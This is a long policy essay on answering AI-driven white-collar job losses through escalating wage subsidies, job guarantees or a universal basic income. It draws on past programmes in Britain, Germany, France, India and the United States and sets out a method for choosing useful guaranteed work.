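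The rule would limit the cost and leave employers little to gain from inflating salaries. *A Counter-Inflationary Job Guarantee for the United Kingdom* (2026) points out that the guarantee's wage would also act as a minimum wage for the whole economy, but one that anyone who wants to work could always earn. Lancaster University's *How to do a jobs guarantee well* recommends jobs that offer training and security as well as pay, because bad jobs can trap people with few prospects.

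The programme is a job guarantee if it gives workers a claim to a job, an employer of last resort and a set wage, even if it's due to end in a few years. To make it permanent, Congress would have to remove the expiry date and the five-year limit on each worker. It would also have to fund the programme as an entitlement, so that the money grows with the number of people who ask for jobs and doesn't run out in October. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposes taxing AI companies in a way that would raise more money as AI use and layoffs rise. The tax would raise money even if employers laid people off before the AI companies made a profit, when a corporate income tax might not.

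A permanent guarantee would let people plan their lives, but it would be hard to reverse if white-collar work recovered. A temporary one could leave participants without work if it didn't. *Taking a Chance on Workers* (2023) provides some evidence on what happens when support ends. It reports a randomised trial of a programme that offered up to 30 weeks of subsidised work, with case managers and some financial help. Access to the programme raised employment by 21 percent and earnings by 30 percent while people were in it. The gains shrank after the help stopped, but participants still had steadier employment, better jobs and higher wellbeing. Those lasting benefits depended on other employers wanting to hire the participants.

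A government that already knows it wants a guarantee could skip the subsidy. *A Counter-Inflationary Job Guarantee for the United Kingdom* proposes a scheme that would start in selected regions and then cover the whole country, with work such as care and environmental restoration. Officials in those regions would have to find tasks, set a wage and manage people from the first day. Austria has partly taken this approach, and Lancaster University reports that the Austrian government has committed money to similar schemes across the country since the local pilot. The subsidy is quicker to set up because firms already have offices and managers. It also commits the government to less if AI turns out not to replace people.

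### A rate that falls when it would need to rise

Leicht and Ball's subsidy shrinks every year and then expires, while escalation needs the opposite. Suppose the subsidy is a credit, and AI cuts the value of a junior's work by $10,000 a year while her salary stays at $60,000:

| Year | Value of her work | Subsidy needed | Subsidy on the schedule | Employer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | +$10,000 |
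| 2 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 | −$6,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $18,000 | −$22,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $12,000 | −$38,000 |
| 5 | Nothing | $60,000 | $6,000 | −$54,000 |

The firm would probably let her go after the first year. But a falling subsidy rate is based on the assumption that her work becomes more valuable. Kunze, Palczynska and Magda (2023) give the usual reason in their review of research on wage subsidies, which is that young workers gain experience while the subsidy lasts and so have a better chance of keeping a job when it ends.

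Congress could keep the five-year decline and raise the starting rate for each new group of workers, to 60 percent next year and 70 percent the year after. But a firm could then replace last year's juniors with new ones who bring a larger subsidy, so the programme would create a series of one-year jobs. The government has to raise a worker's own rate to keep her employed as her work loses value.

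The subsidy rate could follow what happens in the labour market. In *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) reach a similar conclusion about taxing automation. They extend a standard macroeconomic model of automation to compare a world where AI on the whole replaces workers with one where it makes them more valuable. A tax set for either world does a lot of damage in the other. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one raises welfare in both worlds.

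A job subsidy could work on the same principle, rising when people's work loses value and falling when it recovers. The government would then not have to set a fixed decline in the subsidy or promise to increase it. But Choi and Connell's rule responds to wages, and the Stanford payroll data suggest that firms have so far hired fewer junior workers without changing their base pay. A subsidy tied only to wages could therefore stay low while entry-level jobs disappeared.

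The falling rate does give useful information to a government that might escalate. When the credit drops from 50 to 40 percent, a firm starts losing money on any junior whose work is worth less than $36,000. If dismissals jump then, and again a year later, officials can estimate how many juniors produce less than their firm pays for them at each rate. They would learn this well before unemployment rose, but only if they could tell dismissals from people leaving for better jobs.

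### Jobs that exist for the subsidy

At a 25 percent subsidy, a firm pays $45,000 toward each $60,000 job, so it has good reason to want real work in return. At 90 percent it pays only $6,000. At 100 percent it pays nothing, so it can assign any task, including one that mainly makes the firm look good, such as having graduates serve as "community ambassadors". At 108 percent, a firm that doesn't supervise anyone can keep the extra $5,000 per job, or $5 million a year from a thousand invented jobs.

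Inspectors would struggle to stop this. They can check that a worker exists, turned up and got paid, but they can't easily tell whether anybody needed the report she wrote. The worker has little reason to complain about a pointless job that pays $60,000. Judging by the Ugandan employers who chose to pay for pointless work, some managers wouldn't think of it as cheating.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #171* (2026), gave a version of this objection on the day the essay appeared. He agrees that governments should stop taxing workers more heavily than AI, and calls the subsidy a good use of progressive taxation, presumably with limits for high earners. He warns that firms could replace senior staff with subsidised juniors, and that choosing which industries qualify would create openings for corruption and pork. But he also thinks Leicht and Ball assume people will remain useful enough for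 ordinary tax policy to help, which he doesn't expect. If people stay in control of AI at all, he writes, redistribution could keep them fed and housed, but "the jobs will vanish, or they will be rather fully fake."

Mowshowitz also points out that the value of young workers could easily fall below zero if they have no future in the work. A law firm may lose money on a trainee for years because it expects to gain from her later as a partner. If AI will be doing the partner's work by then, the firm only loses money on her, and the subsidy has to exceed her whole wage. This can happen even if AI isn't yet better than she is, because the firm decides based on what it expects.

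Mowshowitz's objection is very strong against raising the subsidy for office jobs. Those are the jobs AI does best, and a high subsidy would keep people in them after the work had gone. The objection is weaker against a job guarantee that sends the same people to tutor children or visit isolated pensioners, because the value of that work doesn't depend on a firm's profit. Some of those jobs would be real even if he is right about offices. Turning the subsidy into a guarantee would therefore mean moving people out of the subsidised jobs as well as raising the rate, which makes it much less like a series of small steps.

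### What firms and voters might learn

If a firm has 200 subsidised juniors whose work is worth $30,000 each, and the subsidy covers $40,000 of each $60,000 wage, the firm gains $10,000 per person, or $2 million a year. It would lose that if Congress moved the money to a public employer, so it has an obvious reason to lobby for a higher subsidy instead. Other employers would join it because a guarantee would raise the wages they have to match, which is one of Tcherneva's aims for it. The unemployed people who would gain most from a public employer have no industry association to lobby for them.

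Some firms might accept a guarantee if they could take part in it. Lancaster University notes that local employers in the Austrian scheme benefited from hosting publicly funded placements. Allowing the same in the United States could reduce opposition, but it would also bring back the problem of invented jobs unless someone other than the host approved the tasks.

The gateway claim also depends on people liking what they become familiar with. Leicht and Ball themselves note that workers already see earlier aid for people who lost jobs to globalisation as a failure. If the first news most voters hear about the subsidy is that a bank claimed $50 million for graduates it would have hired anyway, they may conclude that paying for jobs is a racket. A politician who then proposed a guarantee would have to explain why it would be different.

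A well-run subsidy might not do much to prepare voters for a guarantee either, because most people wouldn't notice it. The money goes to the employer, and a junior employee may never learn that the government pays half of her salary. Even many hiring managers knew little about the Work Opportunity Tax Credit. If workers held a certificate for the subsidy, they would see the public contribution, and that would probably do more to prepare voters than a higher subsidy rate.

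### Starting with a small payment to everyone

The rival path starts with a small universal payment and raises it until it becomes a full basic income. The economist Ioana Marinescu, for instance, proposes a dividend that a government could scale up. It needs far fewer new institutions. Each person already has the claim, there are no tasks to choose and nobody needs an employer. In the invented country where the average income is $60,000, only the amount and the tax rate change:

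| Yearly payment per adult | Gross cost for 270 million adults | Flat tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $270 billion | 1.7% |
| $6,000 | $1.62 trillion | 10% |
| $12,000 | $3.24 trillion | 20% |

*Welfare for the 21st century* points out that people still disagree about who counts as "everyone", and that residency requirements might exclude more people than the work-history rules of traditional benefits. But an official can check an address far more easily than judge the value of a job.

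The cash path also has prominent supporters. In June, Amodei called for both wage insurance and a universal basic income, arguing that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Fortune, 2026). Only a month earlier, he had stressed that automating 90 percent of a job could make people more productive at the rest. A payment to everyone would be useful in either case, though the amount people need would differ greatly.

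Its weakness is that the early steps do little for people who lose their jobs. A payment of $1,000 a year replaces less than 2 percent of a $60,000 salary. For the same $270 billion, the government could subsidise 6.75 million jobs at $40,000 each. If one in five of those jobs were new, 1.35 million people would have a job they otherwise wouldn't. Sperling's objection to equal payments applies here too. In Democracy Journal, he extends it to dividends modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents from the state's oil wealth.

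A small basic income would not necessarily grow either. The basic income campaigner Scott Santens, in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, defends basic income as an AI dividend and a stable floor under people's incomes, and objects to critics who treat it as a replacement for pay. Presenting it as a floor makes it easier to start small. But in the extreme version of the scenario, many people would need it to replace their pay, and the government would have to persuade voters to accept a much larger programme than they had agreed to. People who pay more in tax than they receive would oppose each increase, much as subsidised firms would oppose a public employer.

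A government that subsidizes jobs can still offer workers cash instead when the subsidy gets close to the whole wage. Suppose it pays an employer $60,000 a year to keep an accountant whose work is worth nothing. It could offer her $40,000 a year in cash instead. If she accepts, she prefers the money and her time to the job, and the government saves $20,000 a year. Firms would also find it harder to fill invented jobs, because people who would rather have their time could leave without losing all their income. The cash would attract claims from people who never wanted a job, so the government would have to limit it to people who have a genuine work record and have searched for a job for a long time.

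## Judging the escalation claim against past programmes

No government has yet faced a collapse in white-collar pay, but several have run job subsidies or guaranteed jobs for years. If subsidies tend to grow into guarantees, some of these programmes should have done so. The clearest sign that one had would be that eligible people whom nobody hires have some recourse, such as suing the state or collecting a payment instead.

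### Britain: three jobs schemes in 17 years

Britain is the closest current example, because since this summer it has run both a job subsidy and a youth job guarantee. The government launched an earlier programme, the Future Jobs Fund, in October 2009, when youth unemployment was rising after the financial crisis. According to the Learning and Work Institute, the Department for Work and Pensions pledged 150,000 six-month jobs. Most were for 18- to 24-year-olds who had been out of work for at least six months, and employers had to create the jobs specifically for the programme.

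A new government took office in May 2010 and decided within weeks to wind the Fund down. About 105,000 people had started a job by the time it closed. The prime minister called it one of the most ineffective jobs schemes there had been, but his own officials' 2012 analysis found that its benefits exceeded its costs. NIESR's *The Future Jobs Fund*, a commentary from a London economics institute, gives the results. For each participant, the government lost about £3,100, the participant gained about £4,000 and the employer gained about £6,850, leaving society £7,750 better off. The employer's gain depends on the value of the work, which is hard to measure, but even without it the participant gained £900 more than the government lost.

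The Learning and Work Institute's independent evaluation, *Future Jobs Fund*, put the net cost to government at £3,946 per participant, or just over £9,000 per job outcome, which implies that a little over four in ten participants went on to a job. This was a respectable record for a recession, but ministers had closed the Fund before they had the evidence, and no law required them to wait for it.

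From 2012 the Youth Contract replaced fully funded jobs with a subsidy, which paid employers up to £2,275 for hiring a young person who had been on benefits for six months. Employers said they would have created 76 percent of the jobs anyway. This was the reverse of escalation, because the subsidy was only a small contribution towards an ordinary job.

Fully subsidised jobs returned with the pandemic. Kickstart paid wages for 25 hours a week for six months for 16- to 24-year-olds who were on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and seemed at risk of long-term unemployment. According to the National Audit Office's *Employment support* (2021), the government budgeted £1.9 billion for 250,000 placements, and each cost about £7,000. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Kickstart Scheme* counts 163,000 placements by the time the scheme closed in March 2022. Nobody monitored whether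 the jobs were new, and many began when firms were hiring again. Cominetti and colleagues cite an official estimate of 83 percent deadweight. On that estimate, each additional placement cost about £41,000.

The present guarantee dates from the November 2025 budget. It started with 18- to 21-year-olds who had spent 18 months on Universal Credit looking for work. The government pays for 25 hours a week at the minimum wage for six months, and gives up to £2,650 more to a local organisation that finds the job and supports the worker. In March, ministers raised the age limit to 24 and announced a separate grant of £3,000 for employers who hire someone who has spent six months on the benefit (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Department for Work and Pensions' *Youth Jobs Grant* opened for applications on 30 June, and the first guaranteed jobs followed in August, some of them at the pharmacy chain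 Boots.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | Most the government pays (2025–26 prices) | Places | Deadweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Jobs Fund, 2009–11 | Mainly 18–24, out of work for 6 months | £9,900 | About 105,000 | No estimate |
| Youth Contract, 2012–15 | 18–24, on benefits for 6 months | £3,300 | 160,000 planned | 76% |
| Kickstart, 2020–22 | 16–24, on Universal Credit and at risk | £9,400 | 163,000 | 83% |
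| Jobs Guarantee, 2026–29 | 18–24, on Universal Credit for 18 months (12 from April 2027) | £11,300 | Hundreds so far; 90,000 planned | 42% forecast (range 0 to 83%) |
| Youth Jobs Grant, 2026–29 | 18–24, on Universal Credit for 6 months | £3,000 | 60,000 planned | 86% forecast (range 76 to 96%) |

The grant gives a firm a small payment for hiring someone who has been out of work for six months. If no firm hires that person, the government later pays for the whole job under the guarantee. Cominetti and colleagues expect the two to cost about the same per added year of work, £38,000 for the guarantee and £37,000 for the grant, because the guarantee pays far more but a larger share of its payments add work. Evans puts the grant at £29,000. In both estimates for the grant, only 2,800 of the 20,000 grants made each year add a job.

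Because support increases with the length of a claim, firms also have a reason to delay hiring. From April 2027, a shop that meets a promising candidate ten months into her claim can hire her immediately and receive £3,000, or wait two months and hope to hire her with about £8,650 of her wages and pension contributions paid.

The guarantee's official scope has grown quickly. It became available across Great Britain at the end of November, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026). From April the wait to join falls to 12 months, and people on the health element of Universal Credit can join if they want to. Cominetti and colleagues had recommended both changes in June, but they also wanted the scheme to pay only for new jobs, because its rules let employers fill existing vacancies. Young people leaving care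 will be able to join from the first day of their claim, according to the department's *Care leavers to be fast-tracked into work through guaranteed jobs scheme* (2026), published on 30 November.

The number of planned places has not kept up with the widening of eligibility. FE Week reported in March that raising the age limit had increased the number of places over three years from 55,000 to 90,000. The figure was still about 90,000 in November, after ministers had made all the other groups eligible. An analysis in Newswav's *Starmer's new £1bn youth unemployment plan risks doing little* had already counted 72,000 eligible claimants against an average of 30,000 places a year. The 90,000 may be a forecast of how many people will take a job, and Cominetti and colleagues thought demand under the original rules would be close to supply. But if it is a limit, some people who are guaranteed a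 job will have to wait for one.

Ministers have promised the jobs and fund them through grants to delivery organisations. A later government could stop those grants as easily as an earlier one stopped the Future Jobs Fund, and the people promised jobs would have little recourse. The guarantee came first and the subsidy followed four months later, so the subsidy did not grow into the guarantee.

### A full subsidy in Germany

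Germany has raised a job subsidy about as high as it can go, but has not created a right to a job. From 2007, job centres could pay employers up to 75 percent of the wages of people who had little chance of ordinary work. Since 2019, section 16i of the second book of the Social Code has let them pay 100 percent of the minimum wage, or of the wage in a collective agreement that binds the employer. The full rate lasts two years, then falls to 90 percent in the third year, 80 percent in the fourth and 70 percent in the fifth. Participants usually have to be at least 25 and to have spent six of the past seven years on basic benefits with hardly any work.

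Under the law, employers "can" receive the subsidy, which leaves the decision to the job centre. A claimant therefore needs both an employer who wants her and a job centre with money left in its budget. The coalition that introduced the subsidy hoped to reach 150,000 people. The number in subsidised jobs peaked at a little over 40,000, then fell as job centre budgets tightened.

Parliament made the subsidy permanent in 2023, so Germany has taken two of the steps that escalation would require: a rate that covers the whole wage and no expiry date for the programme. But it hasn't required any public employer to hire the people whom firms turn down, or removed the five-year limit on each worker's subsidy.

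This is probably the best evidence against the idea that a high enough subsidy becomes a guarantee by itself. But it concerns people who have been on benefits for six years, and they are few and have little political influence. Half a million unemployed accountants and lawyers might not accept "can" for so long.

### Permanent contracts in France

France began with guaranteed jobs rather than a subsidy. In 2016 parliament allowed ten small areas to try to offer work to every long-term unemployed resident who wanted it. *Vers une garantie d’emploi ?* ("Towards a job guarantee?", 2025), an official evaluation by the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, describes how these "zero long-term unemployment territories" work. A local committee finds residents who want to take part. Special firms then hire them on permanent contracts, for the hours they choose, to do work that nobody in the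 area already does.

The campaigners argued that long-term unemployment already costs the state a great deal in benefits and lost taxes, and that the state could spend that money on wages instead. According to the Sénat's *Expérimentation « Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée »* (2026), the firm receives 95 percent of the hourly minimum wage for each full-time job. The departments, France's county governments, pay 15 percent of this subsidy and the central government pays the rest. The firm also gets a starting grant of 30 percent of a year's minimum wage for each hire. In the first year, public money can therefore come to 125 percent of the minimum wage, before any help with losses, which pays for the workplace as well as the worker.

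Savings cover less of the scheme's cost than the campaigners had hoped, as government inspectors concluded in 2019. One reason may be that only 37 percent of the people hired had been on the minimum-income benefit that departments pay for, according to Senate figures, so departments were helping to fund many jobs that saved them nothing. The scheme's scientific committee puts the cost at €26,600 a year per full-time job, excluding some management costs and indirect subsidies.

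The evaluations give better evidence on who took part. Most of those hired were women, more than a third were older workers, and many had a recognised disability. The scheme therefore reached people whom employers tend to avoid, but these workers differ from displaced professionals, so its results are a poor guide to how it would work for that group.

On 19 November the National Assembly voted 258 to 3 to make the scheme permanent, according to Mediatico's *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026). Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026) reports that the law followed on 30 November, when the scheme covered about 4,000 employees in 85 territories. New territories can now join, and volunteers qualify after a year without work. The new funding system takes full effect in 2029.

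The scheme's existing workforce helped the bill pass. Before the vote, one of the deputies presenting the bill warned that anyone who opposed it would have to answer for laying off 4,322 people (ASH, *Territoire zéro chômeur*, 2026). The warning was credible because the workers had permanent contracts. Kickstart's placements were due to expire anyway, so ministers had no mass dismissal to explain when the programme ended. The French campaign also had ten years of local organising behind it. In *La loi TZCLD enfin adoptée !*, its president, Grandguillaume (2026), credits volunteers, local councils and the firms.

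But the funding is less secure than the law. The Senate's social affairs committee removed the departments' obligation to take part and gave those already paying a way out, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's text unchanged. In ASH's *TZCLD crée des dynamiques vertueuses* (2026), the campaign's vice-president warns that 1,200 jobs could still disappear without secure funding. France has therefore given people a strong right to keep a guaranteed job but not to get one. People outside the 85 territories have no claim to a job, and people inside them have to wait until a firm has both work and money for them.

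### India's right to work, and who paid for it

India has gone furthest in giving people the right to demand a job. In the early 1970s the state of Maharashtra, which includes Mumbai, expanded public works to help farm labourers through a severe drought. A 1977 law turned the works into a guarantee by entitling rural adults to unskilled manual work if they asked for it. The state paid for this partly by taxing people with city jobs.

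The guarantee was most reliable while its wage was low. In 1988 the wage doubled, in line with the state's minimum wages. The economist Martin Ravallion and two colleagues later found signs that officials had started turning people away to control the cost. A guaranteed job at $25 an hour in the United States would carry the same risk unless the budget could grow with the number of applicants.

In 2005 India's parliament passed a national version, which became known as MGNREGA. It promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. The programme started in the 200 poorest districts and covered all rural India by 2008. If a state didn't provide work within 15 days of a request, it owed the applicant an unemployment allowance.

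The funding rule supported the right by giving states a financial reason to provide work. The central government paid the wages and the states paid the allowance, as Vikaspedia's *Viksit Bharat G RAM G Act 2025* sets out, so a state that refused to open a work site was supposed to spend its own money instead of mostly central funds. When the pandemic sent migrant workers back to their villages, the programme grew from about 2.7 billion days of work to 3.9 billion in a year, with no change in the law.

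In practice, about 44 percent of the rural households that wanted work under the programme in 2009–10 got none, according to Puja Dutta and colleagues at the World Bank. Officials could avoid owing the allowance by not recording the request. A study of more than nine million wage payments, led by Rajendran Narayanan, found that only 21 percent arrived on time in 2016–17. A labourer who waits two months for her wages may reasonably stop asking for work, so falling demand may not mean that fewer people need it.

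The central government could also withhold the money. It stopped funding the programme in West Bengal in 2022, citing corruption, and work there nearly ceased for more than three years. Courts eventually ordered the programme to resume, so the legal right did help, but too late for households that had needed the wages in the meantime.

In December 2025 parliament replaced MGNREGA with a new law, VB-G RAM G, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days and promises weekly wages. The government argued that the old 100 days had often worked as a ceiling and that few households ever reached it, according to LawChakra's *VB-G RAM G Bill 2025 Replaced MGNREGA*. But states can now suspend work for up to 60 days during sowing and harvest. This keeps labourers available to farmers and removes their alternative to farm work when their bargaining position is strongest.

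The change in funding matters more than the extra days. The central government now fixes each state's spending ceiling in advance, and the state has to pay for anything above it, as the People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* explains. Below the ceiling, most states pay 40 percent. Suppose a day's wage is 300 rupees:

| | Old law | New law, below the ceiling | New law, above the ceiling |
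|---|---|---|---|
| Central government pays | 300 | 180 | 0 |
| State pays | 0 | 120 | 300 |

The state still decides whether to open a work site, so it now saves money by turning people away. Sangeetha G (2026) reports in *VB G RAM G* that the states' combined bill is set to rise fourfold, to 353 billion rupees. Nitnaware (2026) reports in *States may have to bear up to 90% of VB-GRAMG cost* that activists claim some states could have to pay nearly 90 percent of the cost if every household got its full 125 days. With a 60 percent central share, that would happen only if the ceiling covered about a sixth of the full cost. This is an extreme case, since many households never ask for all their days, but it shows how far a funded entitlement can fall short of the legal one.

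Employment under the programme fell by half in July, the new law's first month, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). Officials blamed the sowing pause, delays in switching systems and changes in migration. All three are plausible, but one month of data can't show whether they or the new funding rule caused the fall. Nitnaware (2026) reports in *Rural workers’ groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* that workers' groups had complained before July that officials were restricting work and that facial-recognition attendance checks were excluding people. The groups asked the government to stop the change, but it went ahead.

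### How an American work bonus grew

The Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States shows that a small payment tied to work can become a very large one. Congress introduced it in 1975, during a recession, as a temporary measure for low-paid parents. It paid 10 percent of the first $4,000 they earned, up to $400 (about $2,500 in today's money). Senator Russell Long had promoted such a "work bonus" as an alternative to President Nixon's proposal to guarantee families an income whether or not they worked.

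Congress made the Earned Income Tax Credit permanent in 1978, tied it to inflation in 1986, and raised it substantially in 1990 and 1993. It now pays a family with three children up to $8,231 a year. About 23 million households receive it, and it costs about $64 billion a year. People claim it on their tax returns, and the government must pay everyone who qualifies, however many apply.

The credit is the most encouraging precedent for Leicht and Ball, since it outlived its original expiry date and became far more generous. But it has kept the same basic form for 50 years. It adds to pay that someone has already earned, and nobody has to offer the recipient a job.

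The credit would also work badly if people's labour lost its value, because it shrinks as low earners lose income. At low earnings, a parent with one child gets 34 cents for each dollar she earns. If she earns $8,000 she receives $2,720, and if she can't find work she receives nothing. Congress could change the formula, but the credit became popular because it rewards work, and that argument would count against paying people without work.

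### What growth depended on

| Programme | What it began as | What made it grow, stall or end | Size | Can someone without a job demand one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Jobs Fund | Six-month jobs in a recession | A new government closed it | About 105,000 in total | No |
| Kickstart | Six-month jobs in the pandemic | It closed as hiring recovered | 163,000 in total | No |
| British guarantee and grant | Guaranteed jobs for ages 18 to 21, with a grant added later | Ministers have widened eligibility several times | Hundreds in guaranteed jobs so far | Ministers promise one, but through grants |
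| German wage subsidy | A subsidy of up to 75% | The rate reached 100%; job centre budgets limit numbers | Just over 40,000 at its peak | No, the job centre decides |
| French territories | A trial in ten areas | Local campaigners and existing workers; funding is still uncertain | About 4,000 | No, but those hired can stay |
| Indian rural guarantee | Drought relief in one state | A legal right with central funding; a new law caps the funding | More than 50 million households a year under the old law | Yes in law, often not in practice |
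| Earned Income Tax Credit | A temporary bonus of up to $400 | Permanent status, inflation indexing and several increases by Congress | About 23 million households | No |

None of these programmes grew from an employer subsidy into a job guarantee. The programmes in India and France, which came closest to giving people a claim on a job, offered public jobs from the start. A guarantee can begin in one place and spread to a whole country, as Maharashtra's public works did, but that took nearly 30 years after the state's law.

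Crises started most of these programmes but don't seem to have kept them going, since a programme justified by an emergency loses that justification when the emergency passes. Maharashtra passed its job guarantee law after the drought, and Congress made its tax credit permanent after the recession, while Britain let Kickstart lapse. A lasting collapse in white-collar pay would be different because the emergency wouldn't pass, but voters might reasonably expect it to for the first few years.

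In the programmes that reached tens of millions of people, funding also adjusted to the number of claimants. The American credit does this automatically, and India's central government did it imperfectly until this year. Germany and France pay for places out of limited budgets, and their programmes have stayed small. Governments can announce fast growth in eligibility, as in Britain, much more easily than fast growth in funded places.

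Without that kind of funding, a legal right matters less than one might expect. India had the strongest right, yet it turned away millions of people and then replaced the law by an ordinary parliamentary vote. But a right lets people go to court, as in West Bengal, and means a government must end it openly, whereas British ministers needed only to stop accepting applications to end their programme.

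Organised beneficiaries clearly helped in France, where a few thousand permanent employees were backed by a decade of local campaigning. India's workers' groups represented far more people but still lost. Recipients of the American credit hardly organised, but politicians of both parties raised it because they liked what it rewarded. The best-organised beneficiaries of a job subsidy would probably be employers, who have little reason to campaign for a guarantee.

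These cases can't prove much about what makes programmes grow. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so the seven rows in the table are too few to separate their effects. The conditions also tended to occur together, and other things differed, such as which party governed and how rich the country was. The selection is also biased, because small schemes that governments quietly dropped rarely become well-known examples.

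The failure of subsidies to become guarantees is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Youth Contract, the German subsidy and the Earned Income Tax Credit didn't become guarantees, and neither did the Swedish payroll tax cut, the French hiring credit of 2009, the New Jobs Tax Credit or the Work Opportunity Tax Credit. If seven subsidies were a random sample and none escalated, the highest true rate of escalation that the usual 95 percent standard couldn't rule out is

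1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

Perhaps a third of job subsidies could grow into guarantees, and seven cases might still include none that did. Even that figure is too precise, because the seven aren't a random sample and several were never meant to last.

More importantly, all seven programmes operated in economies where most people could still earn a living. Leicht and Ball expect their subsidy to lead to something larger only if AI replaces people permanently. Judging by the record, a subsidy is unlikely to grow into a guarantee in ordinary times, but the record is much weaker evidence of what voters would demand if millions of professionals had lost their pay and didn't expect to get it back.

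## Choosing useful work for displaced professionals

Officials running a job guarantee would have to find work for perhaps millions of former analysts, lawyers and programmers. These people would need the guarantee because AI would cheaply do much of what they do best. Officials would therefore have to look for tasks they can learn, or for the parts of their old jobs that software can't do.

### A test for each task

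For any proposed task, officials should ask who would miss it if nobody did it, what AI or a machine would charge for the same result, how much training and supervision the worker would need, and whose ordinary job she would replace. Together the answers give a rough value for a year of her work:

*q* = (1 − *r*) × min(*u*, *p*) − *t* / *k*

Here *u* is the value of the work to the people who benefit from it, and *p* is the price of getting the same result from a machine. The formula uses the smaller of the two because a town that could buy the result for $2,000 gains only $2,000 when a person supplies it. The share of the work that regular staff would otherwise have done is *r*. The cost of training her, including the time colleagues spend supervising her while she learns, is *t*, and *k* is the number of years she stays.

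Suppose the accountant trains as a home carer. Families value a year of her help at $40,000, no machine can provide it, and regular carers would have done a fifth of it anyway. Her training costs $10,000. A $25-an-hour job costs the government $15,600 a year more than paying her the same amount in cash. If she stays two years, her work is worth $27,000 a year after training costs, so the job is the better choice. If she leaves after six months, training costs $20,000 per year of work and the value falls to $12,000, so cash would have been better.

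The value of the work to its users is the hardest thing to measure, because any town will accept free workers. The New Deal's Works Progress Administration (WPA) partly solved this by asking the local bodies that sponsored its projects to contribute. Its final report, WPA (1946), shows that sponsors paid more than a fifth of the total cost. But the requirement reduced the number of jobs in poorer communities, which often had the most unemployed people. For personal services, a government could instead offer some users a choice between ten hours of help a week and a sum of money, and see how large the sum has to be before most of them choose the money.

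| Work | Who would miss it | Competition from machines in 2026 | Training | Whose job it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability and elder care | Clients and relatives who now go without help | Little for washing, lifting and company | Weeks, with close supervision at first | Home-care aides |
| Tutoring | Pupils who have fallen behind | Strong for explaining, weak for getting a child to turn up | Days to weeks | Teaching assistants |
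| School counselling | Pupils in schools with no counsellor | Strong for forms and information | Usually a master's degree | Few people's, where no post exists |
| Legal, debt and benefits advice | People facing eviction or unpaid bills | Strong for drafting, weak for going to court with someone | Little for former lawyers and accountants | Legal aid and charity staff |
| Electrical grid | Anyone who loses power | Little for work on the lines | Around four years | Utility crews and contractors |
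| Building and retrofitting homes | People in cold or overcrowded homes | Strong for design and permits, little on site | Weeks for insulation, years for skilled trades | Construction workers |
| Wildfire prevention | Households near overgrown land | Some on flat ground, little on steep slopes | Days to weeks | Forestry contractors |

### Care, tutoring and advice

Care work is clearly needed, but it may not suit the people who need jobs. Sperling himself rejects a "coder-to-care worker" vision that assumes every displaced worker can or wants to move into care. In Democracy Journal he cites research by David Autor and colleagues on American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Employment there eventually recovered through health, education and other services, but the new jobs went more to people entering the labour market than to those who had lost factory work. About 40 percent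 of the workers who support people with intellectual and developmental disabilities leave within a year, often for better-paid service jobs. A guarantee that placed displaced professionals in this work against their wishes could increase turnover, and clients would lose familiar helpers more often.

Schools are also badly short of counsellors and psychologists. Twelve states have fewer than one counsellor for every 400 students, and nationally there is one school psychologist for every 1,127. Hardly any former analysts could fill these posts soon, because most states require a master's degree. Tutoring is more realistic, because a former programmer could learn to help a group of 13-year-olds with algebra in a few weeks, and AI could prepare the exercises.

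The most promising jobs for displaced professionals probably use their existing knowledge and involve dealing with people. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. AI can draft a tenant's defence in seconds, but a former lawyer can find out that the tenant has thrown away the key letter, and represent her in court. An accountant could do similar work with families in debt. Sperling also wants "job navigators" to help people coming out of prison or recovering from addiction.

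How long such jobs remain useful depends on how much people value human help. Sperling argues that many people will still want a human teacher or carer even when machines can imitate one. He quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who doesn't want to trust his medical fate to ChatGPT with no doctor involved. Sperling's argument is plausible for a dementia patient who needs a familiar face. But many people who say they prefer a human adviser might use the software if it answered at midnight and the human had a three-week waiting list. Officials should measure the preference for human help in each service rather than assume it applies to all of them.

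### Steyer's plan for California

*A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California, promised a "good-paying job with benefits" to every Californian affected by AI. The jobs would include modernising the electrical grid, building and retrofitting homes, clearing vegetation to reduce wildfires, creating parks, and working in health care, social services and education. A new AI Worker Protection Administration would manage the investments. To pay for them, Steyer would have asked voters to approve a tax of a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that companies process with AI.

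The plan gives no wage, number of jobs or total cost. At $25 an hour and the $78,000 per job estimated earlier, 100,000 jobs would cost $7.8 billion a year. The plan also doesn't define the tax closely enough to estimate how much it would raise. If the tax is charged per token, a hundredth of a cent each comes to $100 per million tokens, which could easily exceed the price of the AI.

Limiting the guarantee to people affected by AI would also be difficult to administer. Economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI, so a caseworker could hardly determine whether AI was the reason a firm let an accountant go. Basing eligibility on time out of work would be much simpler.

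Steyer's infrastructure work is needed but suits displaced professionals poorly. Line workers train for about four years, so a 55-year-old analyst would have few working years left to use the skill. Private utilities own most of California's grid and recover the cost of upgrades from customers, so the state could also pay for work the utilities would have done anyway. The office jobs on these projects, such as permits and purchasing, would suit former professionals straight away, but AI can already do much of that work.

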